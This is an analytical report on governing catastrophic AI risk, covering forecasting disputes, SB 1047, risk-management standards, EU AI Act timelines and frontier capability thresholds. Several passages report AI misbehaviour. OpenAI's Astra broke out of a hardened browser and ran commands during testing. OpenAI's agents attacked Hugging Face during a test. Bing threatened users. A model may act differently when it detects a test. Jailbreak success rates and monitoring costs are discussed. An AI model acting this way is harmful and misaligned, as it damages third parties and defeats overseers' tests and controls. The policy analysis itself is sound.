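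The example leaves out people's aversion to catastrophic risk. It counts a 2% chance of losing $1,000 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $20 billion, but most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble. Including this aversion would favour acting somewhat earlier than the table indicates.

### Where would the probability come from?

The harder objection is that nobody knows the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify an estimate. Forecasters can count similar past events, as insurers do, but no past event is similar enough. They can reason from a trusted model, as scientists do for asteroid impacts, but no such model exists for AI. The remaining option is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

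They point to a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. In the worked example, the experts' median would justify spending the $4 billion and the superforecasters' would not. (Extinction would be incomparably worse than losing $1,000 billion, so this shows only how much can depend on whom a government asks.)

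Track records don't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true odds and another who is equally good but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate every risk smaller than that, yet under one common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. Todd found that superforecasters have since underestimated the pace of AI progress, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on their low figure. But skill at forecasting AI progress may not carry over to forecasting extinction, or the reverse.

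Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that help under a wide range of estimates of the risk, even if it turns out to be negligible. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

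A reader commented on the essay, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if the odds are so uncertain, and whether a robust policy shouldn't also help if the risk is high. The objection is fair, because their own policy advice relies on their view of the future. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend promoting competition and the open release of models, while conceding that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They hedge by advising governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

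In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) starts from the same uncertainty and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his view, the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real case is so dangerous, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

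Price argues that rough probabilities are normal in such decisions. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned against launching in the cold, even though they had no large statistical trials to support them. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died.

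One objection to Price is that anyone could block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This will not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject those probabilities.

The two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict AI, as a court puts it on the prosecution, while Price puts it on those who would dismiss the danger. Where the burden should fall depends on the measure. A ban on a whole line of research is a serious loss of freedom and should need strong justification, but a duty to file a report is far less serious than a criminal conviction and shouldn't need the same standard of proof. Price's principle is a good reason to investigate an unlikely catastrophe, but it gives much less guidance on what to prohibit.

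### California's veto

California faced such a decision in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies that supplied their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Developers would have needed to be able to turn off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summarised most of the other requirements as having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

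While the bill was on the governor's desk, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a statement on how to make such choices. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. They did not define "highly committal", though bans and licences would presumably qualify. They asked for more research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a specific model capability, to policy responses. People who disagreed about whether AI would ever enable large cyberattacks might still agree on what to do if it did.

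Five days later Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting. He also wanted any California law to be based on empirical evidence and science. Yet he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public.

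The bill's supporters thought the evidence was already good enough to act on. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, made an argument about marginal risk when he told the broadcaster KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms in question, such as shutting down the electric grid, and that the issue was whether AI would make this easier. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might emerge quickly.

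Newsom's two objections are in tension. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, the remedy is a broader bill. He also offered no more empirical evidence for that danger than the legislature had for its own concern. Nor did he specify how much evidence would be enough, and a demand for evidence without a threshold is hard to satisfy because an opponent can always ask for more.

Newsom did, however, ask three experts to help the state work out an approach, and their working group produced the California report in June 2025. The group took no position on any particular bill, but it accepted a much wider range of evidence than his message had suggested, including historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests, in which experts deliberately try to make a system fail. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict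 that it would do extensive harm. They also cite researchers at ExxonMobil, who projected the course of global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

The working group also recorded how much had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and in April 2025 the company wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Some of the evidence Newsom wanted had therefore appeared within nine months, which supports the case for waiting. But much of it came from companies that chose to publish it, and the state had no assurance that they would. California has since passed a narrower law, SB 53.

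### Evidence from the companies concerned

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a government that waits for evidence will get a skewed sample, partly because companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive remarks than about its subtler biases. A good safety record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

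Financial ties to industry may skew the sample further. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that a large majority of computer science academics had worked for big technology companies or taken funding from them. They add that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 statement, including a vice-president at Meta, had business ties that it did not list. A note added later acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them.

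Casper and colleagues use tobacco as their main precedent. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. Tobacco companies confirmed it in their own research but publicly stressed the uncertainty and called for more studies. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues print this testimony beside an uncomfortably similar letter from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047.

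But similar words can be reasonable in one case and not in the other. In 1965 the evidence existed, and the tobacco industry was hiding or disputing it. Probably no one has conclusive evidence about a permanent loss of control over AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, who also discuss tobacco at length, say they do not assume AI companies have the same motives. The tobacco precedent is therefore a better argument for making companies disclose what they know than for restricting what they build.

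The bias could also run the other way. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* points out that some AI leaders stress the dangers of their own technology, and offers the cynical explanation that they may want regulators to see them as the only people who can solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that expert estimates are too high because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. A regulator who knows only that the evidence is biased can't tell which way to correct it and needs more independent sources.

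Some of these sources already reach American regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on federal AI policy, found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more citations of research and law than other commenters. That is mildly reassuring, but outsiders can cite only public material, and they may never see a developer's internal tests.

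### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues propose resolving this dilemma by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

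They list 15 goals for such rules:

- Governments would set up AI governance institutes and require developers to register frontier systems, including those they keep in-house.
- Developers would document each system's intended behaviour and basic features, their own risk assessments, assessments by independent third parties, and their plans for reducing risk.
- They would also document how they monitor systems after release, their security measures, their use of computing power, and any procedures for shutting a system down.
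- The public would see redacted versions of these documents and the authorities full ones, and courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its peers.
- Developers would label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

By their count, the European Union had at least partly adopted 14 of these goals as of February 2025. The United States had fully met one, by having an AI safety institute.

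Requiring documentation would also fix a weakness in liability. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, since an opponent could later use the document in court. Liability alone can therefore lead a company to learn less about its own product, or at least to record less. If the law required a record, the company would have to look for dangers and would then have reason to address any it found.

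The worked example shows why such rules can be worth having even when the risk is small. If prompt incident reports let late action avert 15% of the loss instead of 10%, the improvement would be worth $1 billion at a 2% probability and $50 million at 0.1%. A reporting rule that cost $20 million would pay for itself at either probability, so people with very different estimates of the danger could all support it.

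Several proposals for managing AI risk have a good deal in common, although the debate is often described as a choice between strict regulation and none. Narayanan and Kapoor favour reporting of harmful incidents, whistleblower protection, and transparency from developers of high-stakes systems. The California working group also recommends incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues suggest a registry of capable models and reports of incidents such as model theft.

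The distinction between procedural and substantive rules is less helpful in borderline cases. Much of SB 1047 dealt with process, since it required developers to write and publish a safety policy. But its requirements to follow that policy and keep a working off switch limited conduct. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, ask developers only to document whether they have an off switch. A rule that requires testing before release is substantive if developers must hold back a model that fails, but procedural if they can record the result and release the model anyway.

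Process rules also burden developers. Casper and colleagues consider the burden light because the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. That reasoning applies less well to a small company without a compliance department, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues warn against burdens that unfairly favour established firms. Another objection is that paperwork leads to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to act, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This is a strong reply to critics who have asked for evidence-based policy.

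The more serious limitation is time, because a process rule helps only if someone can read the reports and respond before the harm occurs. Hundreds of AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 within days, far faster than any legislature could have reacted. For fast risks, governments have to decide on the substantive response in advance and let the evidence trigger it. The blueprint that Bommasani, Arora and colleagues proposed would do this. Casper and colleagues called the plan for producing that blueprint unworkably vague, and the plan does leave out the difficult part, choosing the triggers.

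### Do future risks crowd out present harms?

Some critics object to the whole discussion because they think talk of extinction distracts from biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation, and that this distraction suits technology companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price replies that responsible regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, although he accepts that time and money are limited.

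The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024, they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in a single style, so that any differences in the groups' answers would come from the content, not the style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

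The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That finding was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the third and largest study did not reproduce it. There, participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

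A separate test of campaign messages fits this pattern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that, among 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. It recommends talking about nearby harms. Talk of extinction does not seem to distract the public easily.

Regulators and research funders might be easier to distract than the people in the experiments. The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, not how a legislature spends its time or a foundation its money. A committee that holds hearings on superintelligence has less time for hearings on deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction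 in individuals but leaves the question open for institutions.

California's experience in 2024 gives little support to the charge that arguing about catastrophic AI risks keeps legislators from acting on present harms. In the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks" of AI. These bills passed during a year of loud argument about catastrophe, though nobody can tell how many more might have passed without it.

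## Applying management standards to documented risks

The "specific, known risks" that Newsom legislated on suit a routine that factories, banks and hospitals already follow. An organisation lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each harm would be, reduces the harms it considers unacceptable, and keeps checking. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, divide the work into five stages:

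- Planning sets out the system's purpose and boundaries, and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
- Identification finds the sources of risk, the events they could lead to and any controls that already exist.
- Analysis estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm.
- Evaluation compares those estimates with the criteria.
- Mitigation reduces the risk until it meets them.

Throughout the process, the organisation also keeps records, consults other people and monitors the results. The order of the stages is itself a safeguard, because a company that sets its criteria after seeing the test results can choose ones its product already meets.

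### A hiring tool, step by step

In this invented example, a company sells software that screens job applications from members of two ethnic groups, A and B. At the planning stage, the company writes down that the tool is only for entry-level call-centre jobs. It also decides that the share of qualified people the tool wrongly rejects must not differ between the groups by more than three percentage points.

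The company then looks for sources of risk. It trained the tool on past hiring decisions, so the tool may have picked up the recruiters' prejudices. The tool may also mark people down for gaps in employment, which are more common in group B. And an employer might use it to fill senior jobs, for which nobody has tested it.

For the analysis, experienced recruiters pick 1,000 qualified applicants from each group, and the company runs their applications through the tool. It wrongly rejects 10% of group A and 20% of group B. The margin of error on that ten-point gap is about three points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 people in each group, the margin would be about 14 points, and chance could have explained the gap. An employer with 500 qualified applicants from group B each year would lose 100 of them, twice as many as at group A's error rate.

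The difference in error rates is well over three points, so the company removes employment gaps from the data, retrains the tool and tests it on new applicants. The error rates are now 11% and 13%. The tool meets the criterion and rejects fewer qualified people overall, though slightly more from group A. But the margin of error is still almost three points, so the true difference could be nearly five. To be confident that it was below three, the company would need to test about 10,000 people from each group.

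Monitoring is hard because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done in the job, so someone has to reread a random sample of rejected applications. If the gap has widened, perhaps because a new customer attracts different applicants, the company has to go back and look for the cause.

All this requires data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally restricts. The EU's AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this permission to organisations that use the systems, so an employer can run its own check. Anyone who uses the data this way must record why no other data would work, restrict access to it and delete it afterwards.

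The company still has to use judgement in choosing three points rather than one or ten, and in choosing to compare wrongful rejections. A tool could meet that criterion and still let through many more unqualified people from one group than from the other. But once the company has made these choices, an outsider can repeat the test and see whether the tool passes.

### What the standards ask for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the standards for managing AI risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a widely used alternative.

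| Document | What it asks for | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A management system for AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and continual improvement | Yes, for an organisation, by an outside auditor |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | A general risk-management process, adapted to AI | No, because it is guidance |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) | Attention to hazards, foreseeable misuse and remaining risk when committees write safety standards | No, because it is a guide for standards writers |
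| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Four activities: govern, map, measure and manage | No, because it is voluntary guidance without a certification scheme |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation works, not whether a particular product is safe. An auditor could confirm that the hiring company has a procedure for assessing bias and follows it. But the standard sets no limit on the gap between two groups, so a rival that tolerated a 15-point gap could in principle hold the same certificate. An employer that wants a fair tool should also ask for the test results.

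NIST's framework is more specific about context. In its "map" activity, an organisation states why it is developing a system, what the system needs to do, and whom it could affect. NIST also provides for "profiles" that adapt the framework to a sector such as finance or healthcare.

The documents also define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general standard on which ISO/IEC 23894 builds, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include opportunities. Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm. If the hiring company bought insurance against discrimination lawsuits, this would count as treating the risk under ISO 31000 because it protects the company's finances, but the rejected applicants would be no better off. Ziosi and colleagues exclude such measures from their account of mitigation because they do not reduce harm, and they give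 Guide 51 priority where people's safety is at stake. A legislator who copies a management standard into law should check which definition it uses.

### Europe's high-risk rules and their delay

The AI Act makes much of this routine a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use appears on a list. The National Law Review reports that the list includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

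The developer of a listed hiring tool will have to manage the tool's risks, train and test it on data that meet quality criteria, and write technical documentation. The tool will have to keep logs, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer will also have to monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. In most cases, though, the developer will check its own compliance. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor.

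Some listed systems are exempt from these duties because they pose no significant risk. The developer decides whether a system qualifies and must document the decision, which the authorities can ask to see. This partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that a high-risk label would cover harmless programs, but it requires trusting developers to classify their own products.

The Act doesn't specify how large a gap in error rates is acceptable. It leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. A developer that follows one of these standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities assume it has met the corresponding legal requirement unless there is evidence to the contrary. Other developers can comply in their own way but have to show that they meet the requirement.

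The standards are very late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies as EN 18286 on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Developers now have an official standard for organising their work but are still waiting for most of the others. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) added a complaint about how openly the standards bodies work.

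Because of these delays, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union's two main reasons were that the standards and other guidance were not ready and that many member states had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. It argued that applying the duties anyway would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the original date.

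The European Commission first proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Members of the European Parliament preferred fixed dates because they would be more predictable, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law sets fixed dates, so companies know when their duties begin, but the duties could begin before the standards are complete.

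The delay also leaves people who apply for jobs before December 2027 relying on older discrimination and data protection law, which doesn't require developers to run the tests described above. Some systems may stay exempt for longer. A developer that puts a system on the market before its deadline can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. The hiring company might therefore hesitate to retrain a biased tool, in case the improvement triggered the full set of duties.

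### A ban on one documented harm

The Omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties also banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude or sexual images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The EU moved quickly to ban AI "nudifier" apps. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to worldwide outrage that year over non-consensual nudes generated by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. Until then, EU law had dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency (Euronews, 2026). Lawmakers had little doubt that such images cause harm, and *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief by Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes clear evidence that the images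 overwhelmingly affect women and discourage them from taking part in public life.

The AI Act ban covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported a ban but warned that careless drafting could prohibit legitimate uses. The final text exempts cartoonish images, medical uses with the patient's consent, and edits that do not make an existing picture more explicit.

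The rule is simple for an app whose purpose is to undress people, and it doesn't depend on a committee first writing a technical standard. General image generators are more complicated. Selling one is illegal if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned material without significant technical changes, and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably. The European Union suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. The developer therefore has to do ordinary risk management by anticipating misuse, measuring how often its safeguards fail and correcting them.

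The law sets no acceptable failure rate. If users made a million attempts and a filter stopped 99.9% of them, 1,000 images would still get through. Regulators or courts will have to decide whether that is reliable prevention.

A prohibition works well here because an app built to create nude images of people without their consent has almost no legitimate use, so society loses little by banning it. But it makes more sense to limit the errors of hiring software than to ban it, because human recruiters also make mistakes and discriminate, and a well-tested tool might do better.

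### Where the method fails for frontier AI

Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly address narrow AI, and that standards bodies largely developed them before general-purpose systems emerged. Taking a frontier model through the same steps as the hiring tool makes the difficulties clear.

Planning is the first step to fail, because a frontier model has no stable use. The hiring company could specify "entry-level call-centre jobs" as the intended use and test for that. A frontier model might screen job applications for one user and write code for a power company for another. What it can do also depends on the user's instructions, the tools it can access and the software around it. The developer therefore has to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most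 organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

The analysis then lacks a failure history. The hiring company had 2,000 applications for which it knew the right answer, but no comparable set of cases exists for AI-assisted pandemics. A clean test record also proves less than it seems to. As a rule of thumb, if a system passes a number of independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below three divided by that number. After a thousand clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean tests, and even those would be weak evidence if the model behaved differently when it detected a test.

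Risk evaluation is difficult because there is no agreement about what is acceptable. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) call evaluation arguably the hardest step for general-purpose AI, because it combines technical and moral judgement. In a mature industry, an engineer can sometimes look up an acceptable threshold in a standard that the legislator has approved, but frontier AI developers have no such standard. Gipiškis and colleagues also argue that the moral judgement should reflect what society as a whole finds acceptable, and that a developer's engineers or managers should not make it alone.

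Ziosi and colleagues identify three kinds of problem: scientists disagree, common practice at AI companies conflicts with established risk management, or people agree on what to do but fail to do it. The break-in at Hugging Face belongs largely to the third kind. OpenAI already intended to isolate its agents, so a standard that only required isolation would have added little. Requiring someone to try to break the isolation beforehand might have helped more.

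The organisational parts of the method are easier to apply, because a company can name the person responsible for a risk without knowing how likely it is. For example, under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, developers assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking severe risks (DG CNECT, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

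### Writing general-purpose risks into standards

Gipiškis and colleagues at the AI Standards Lab tried to fill the gap by doing some of the committees' drafting. They compiled a catalogue of risk sources and measures to manage them, covering training, testing, release and cybersecurity. In one entry, they warn that large amounts of data collected from the web are hard to filter, which makes it easier for an attacker to plant harmful examples. They put the catalogue in the public domain so that anyone could copy its text into a standard, with or without credit.

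The entries describe each measure but deliberately do not specify when a developer should use it. This makes the text easy to reuse under different laws but leaves the most contentious decisions to the committee. The catalogue works best as a checklist that makes developers less likely to overlook a danger, though Gipiškis and colleagues warn that it is incomplete.

They also label some measures "experimental", such as training a model so that it is expensive to adapt for malicious purposes. The label matters in Europe because the Commission's request for standards under the AI Act defines the "state of the art" as what people in the field accept as good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. This definition protects companies from having to use unproven techniques. But some of the techniques that matter most for frontier models may be unproven, so a standard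 that excludes them until they mature will lag behind the models.

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists that could include the catalogue, and by October 2026 the Commission had still not requested one, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity. Four of the catalogue's six authors have also helped to write *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which lists what researchers, companies and standards bodies still have to work out. By design, it proposes no solutions.

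## Setting capability thresholds and testing models against them

Because there is no record of past failures for the worst risks, most leading developers of frontier models have turned to the narrower question of what a model can do. An if-then standard specifies in advance that if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place before continuing development or releasing the model.

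Such a standard starts from a risk scenario, such as a small group that wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the laboratory skill. The standard sets the threshold at the model ability that would remove this obstacle, such as guiding a beginner through the work. Evaluators then test whether a model has this ability. If it does, or if they can't rule it out, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous biology questions and better protection of the model's weights. Finally, someone decides whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

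This approach requires little of a developer until its models come near a threshold. It can also speed up safety work, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023. If a company's policy forbids training a more capable model until certain protections exist, its staff have a strong reason to finish them.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven promised to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Magic and xAI set thresholds without that promise, so their tests could miss that a model has crossed one.

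The law now refers to these thresholds too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess them. The EU's Code of Practice asks for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that there is always another tripwire ahead. (Legislators often use the computing power spent on training to decide which developers a law covers, but a capability threshold concerns what the model can do.)

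### OpenAI's Astra, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A "High" model makes existing kinds of severe harm significantly more likely and needs safeguards against those harms before release. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development too. In the summer of 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity.

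On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached a threshold the company had written more than a year earlier. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

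OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. When experts set it to work on a hardened browser, it broke out and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

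OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added filters and monitoring, and at first limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try again. If ten attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 59%, so the other safeguards matter a great deal.

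Those layers require extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out that the restrictions also hinder people who defend computer systems. OpenAI nevertheless judged that the safeguards had "sufficiently" reduced the risk, and it released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

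This is partly how an if-then standard should work. OpenAI had published the threshold long before the model existed, the tests found the ability, and the result delayed some of the work. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards itself, and it never gave a figure for "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already criticized the framework for setting no level of assurance for safeguards, which means it isn't much of a commitment.

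The framework also failed to prevent the summer's most serious event, an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in response, but no threshold had prompted it to act sooner. It had rated the agents' models below Critical, so its policy required full safeguards only before release, and the attack happened during a test. OpenAI believes the safeguards then on its commercial products would have prevented the attack. It has since promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. An if-then standard therefore has to specify when safeguards must start, as well as which capability triggers them.

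### One risk in three frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have a threshold for models that help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's current policy is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), and Google's is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
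|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with low to medium resources |
| What the model can do | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Give meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Give help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
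| Compared with | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Safeguards | At least as strong as its present filters, access controls and security | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | Enough to make the remaining risk acceptable before public release, with a written safety case |
| Another level | Help that replaces rare experts in designing new weapons | Help with a dangerous new threat, or production without human help | A lower level, for significant but not severe harm |

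An evaluator who applied all three to the same model could get three different answers. A model that helps a chemistry graduate recreate a known poison capable of injuring dozens of people might count as High at OpenAI, because the threshold itself refers only to a novice and a known threat. The same model might fall short of Anthropic's threshold, which requires the potential for catastrophic damage, and reach only Google's lower level. Even the High rating is debatable, because OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and this poison would do far less. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic quantifies how much help is "meaningful" or "significant", so observers with the same information could easily disagree, which is the weakness that the UK government warned about in 2023.

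A company that compared each model only with the one before could miss a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten releases each raised an attacker's chances by 20%, together they would multiply those chances by about six. OpenAI and Google avoid this problem by comparing new models with a fixed baseline in the past.

But competitors' models can still affect the final decision. Google may take into account that another company's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. A single release under these conditions often adds little risk, because an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere. But if the whole industry follows this reasoning, the least careful company can lower the standard for everyone else.

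### What the revisions weakened and strengthened

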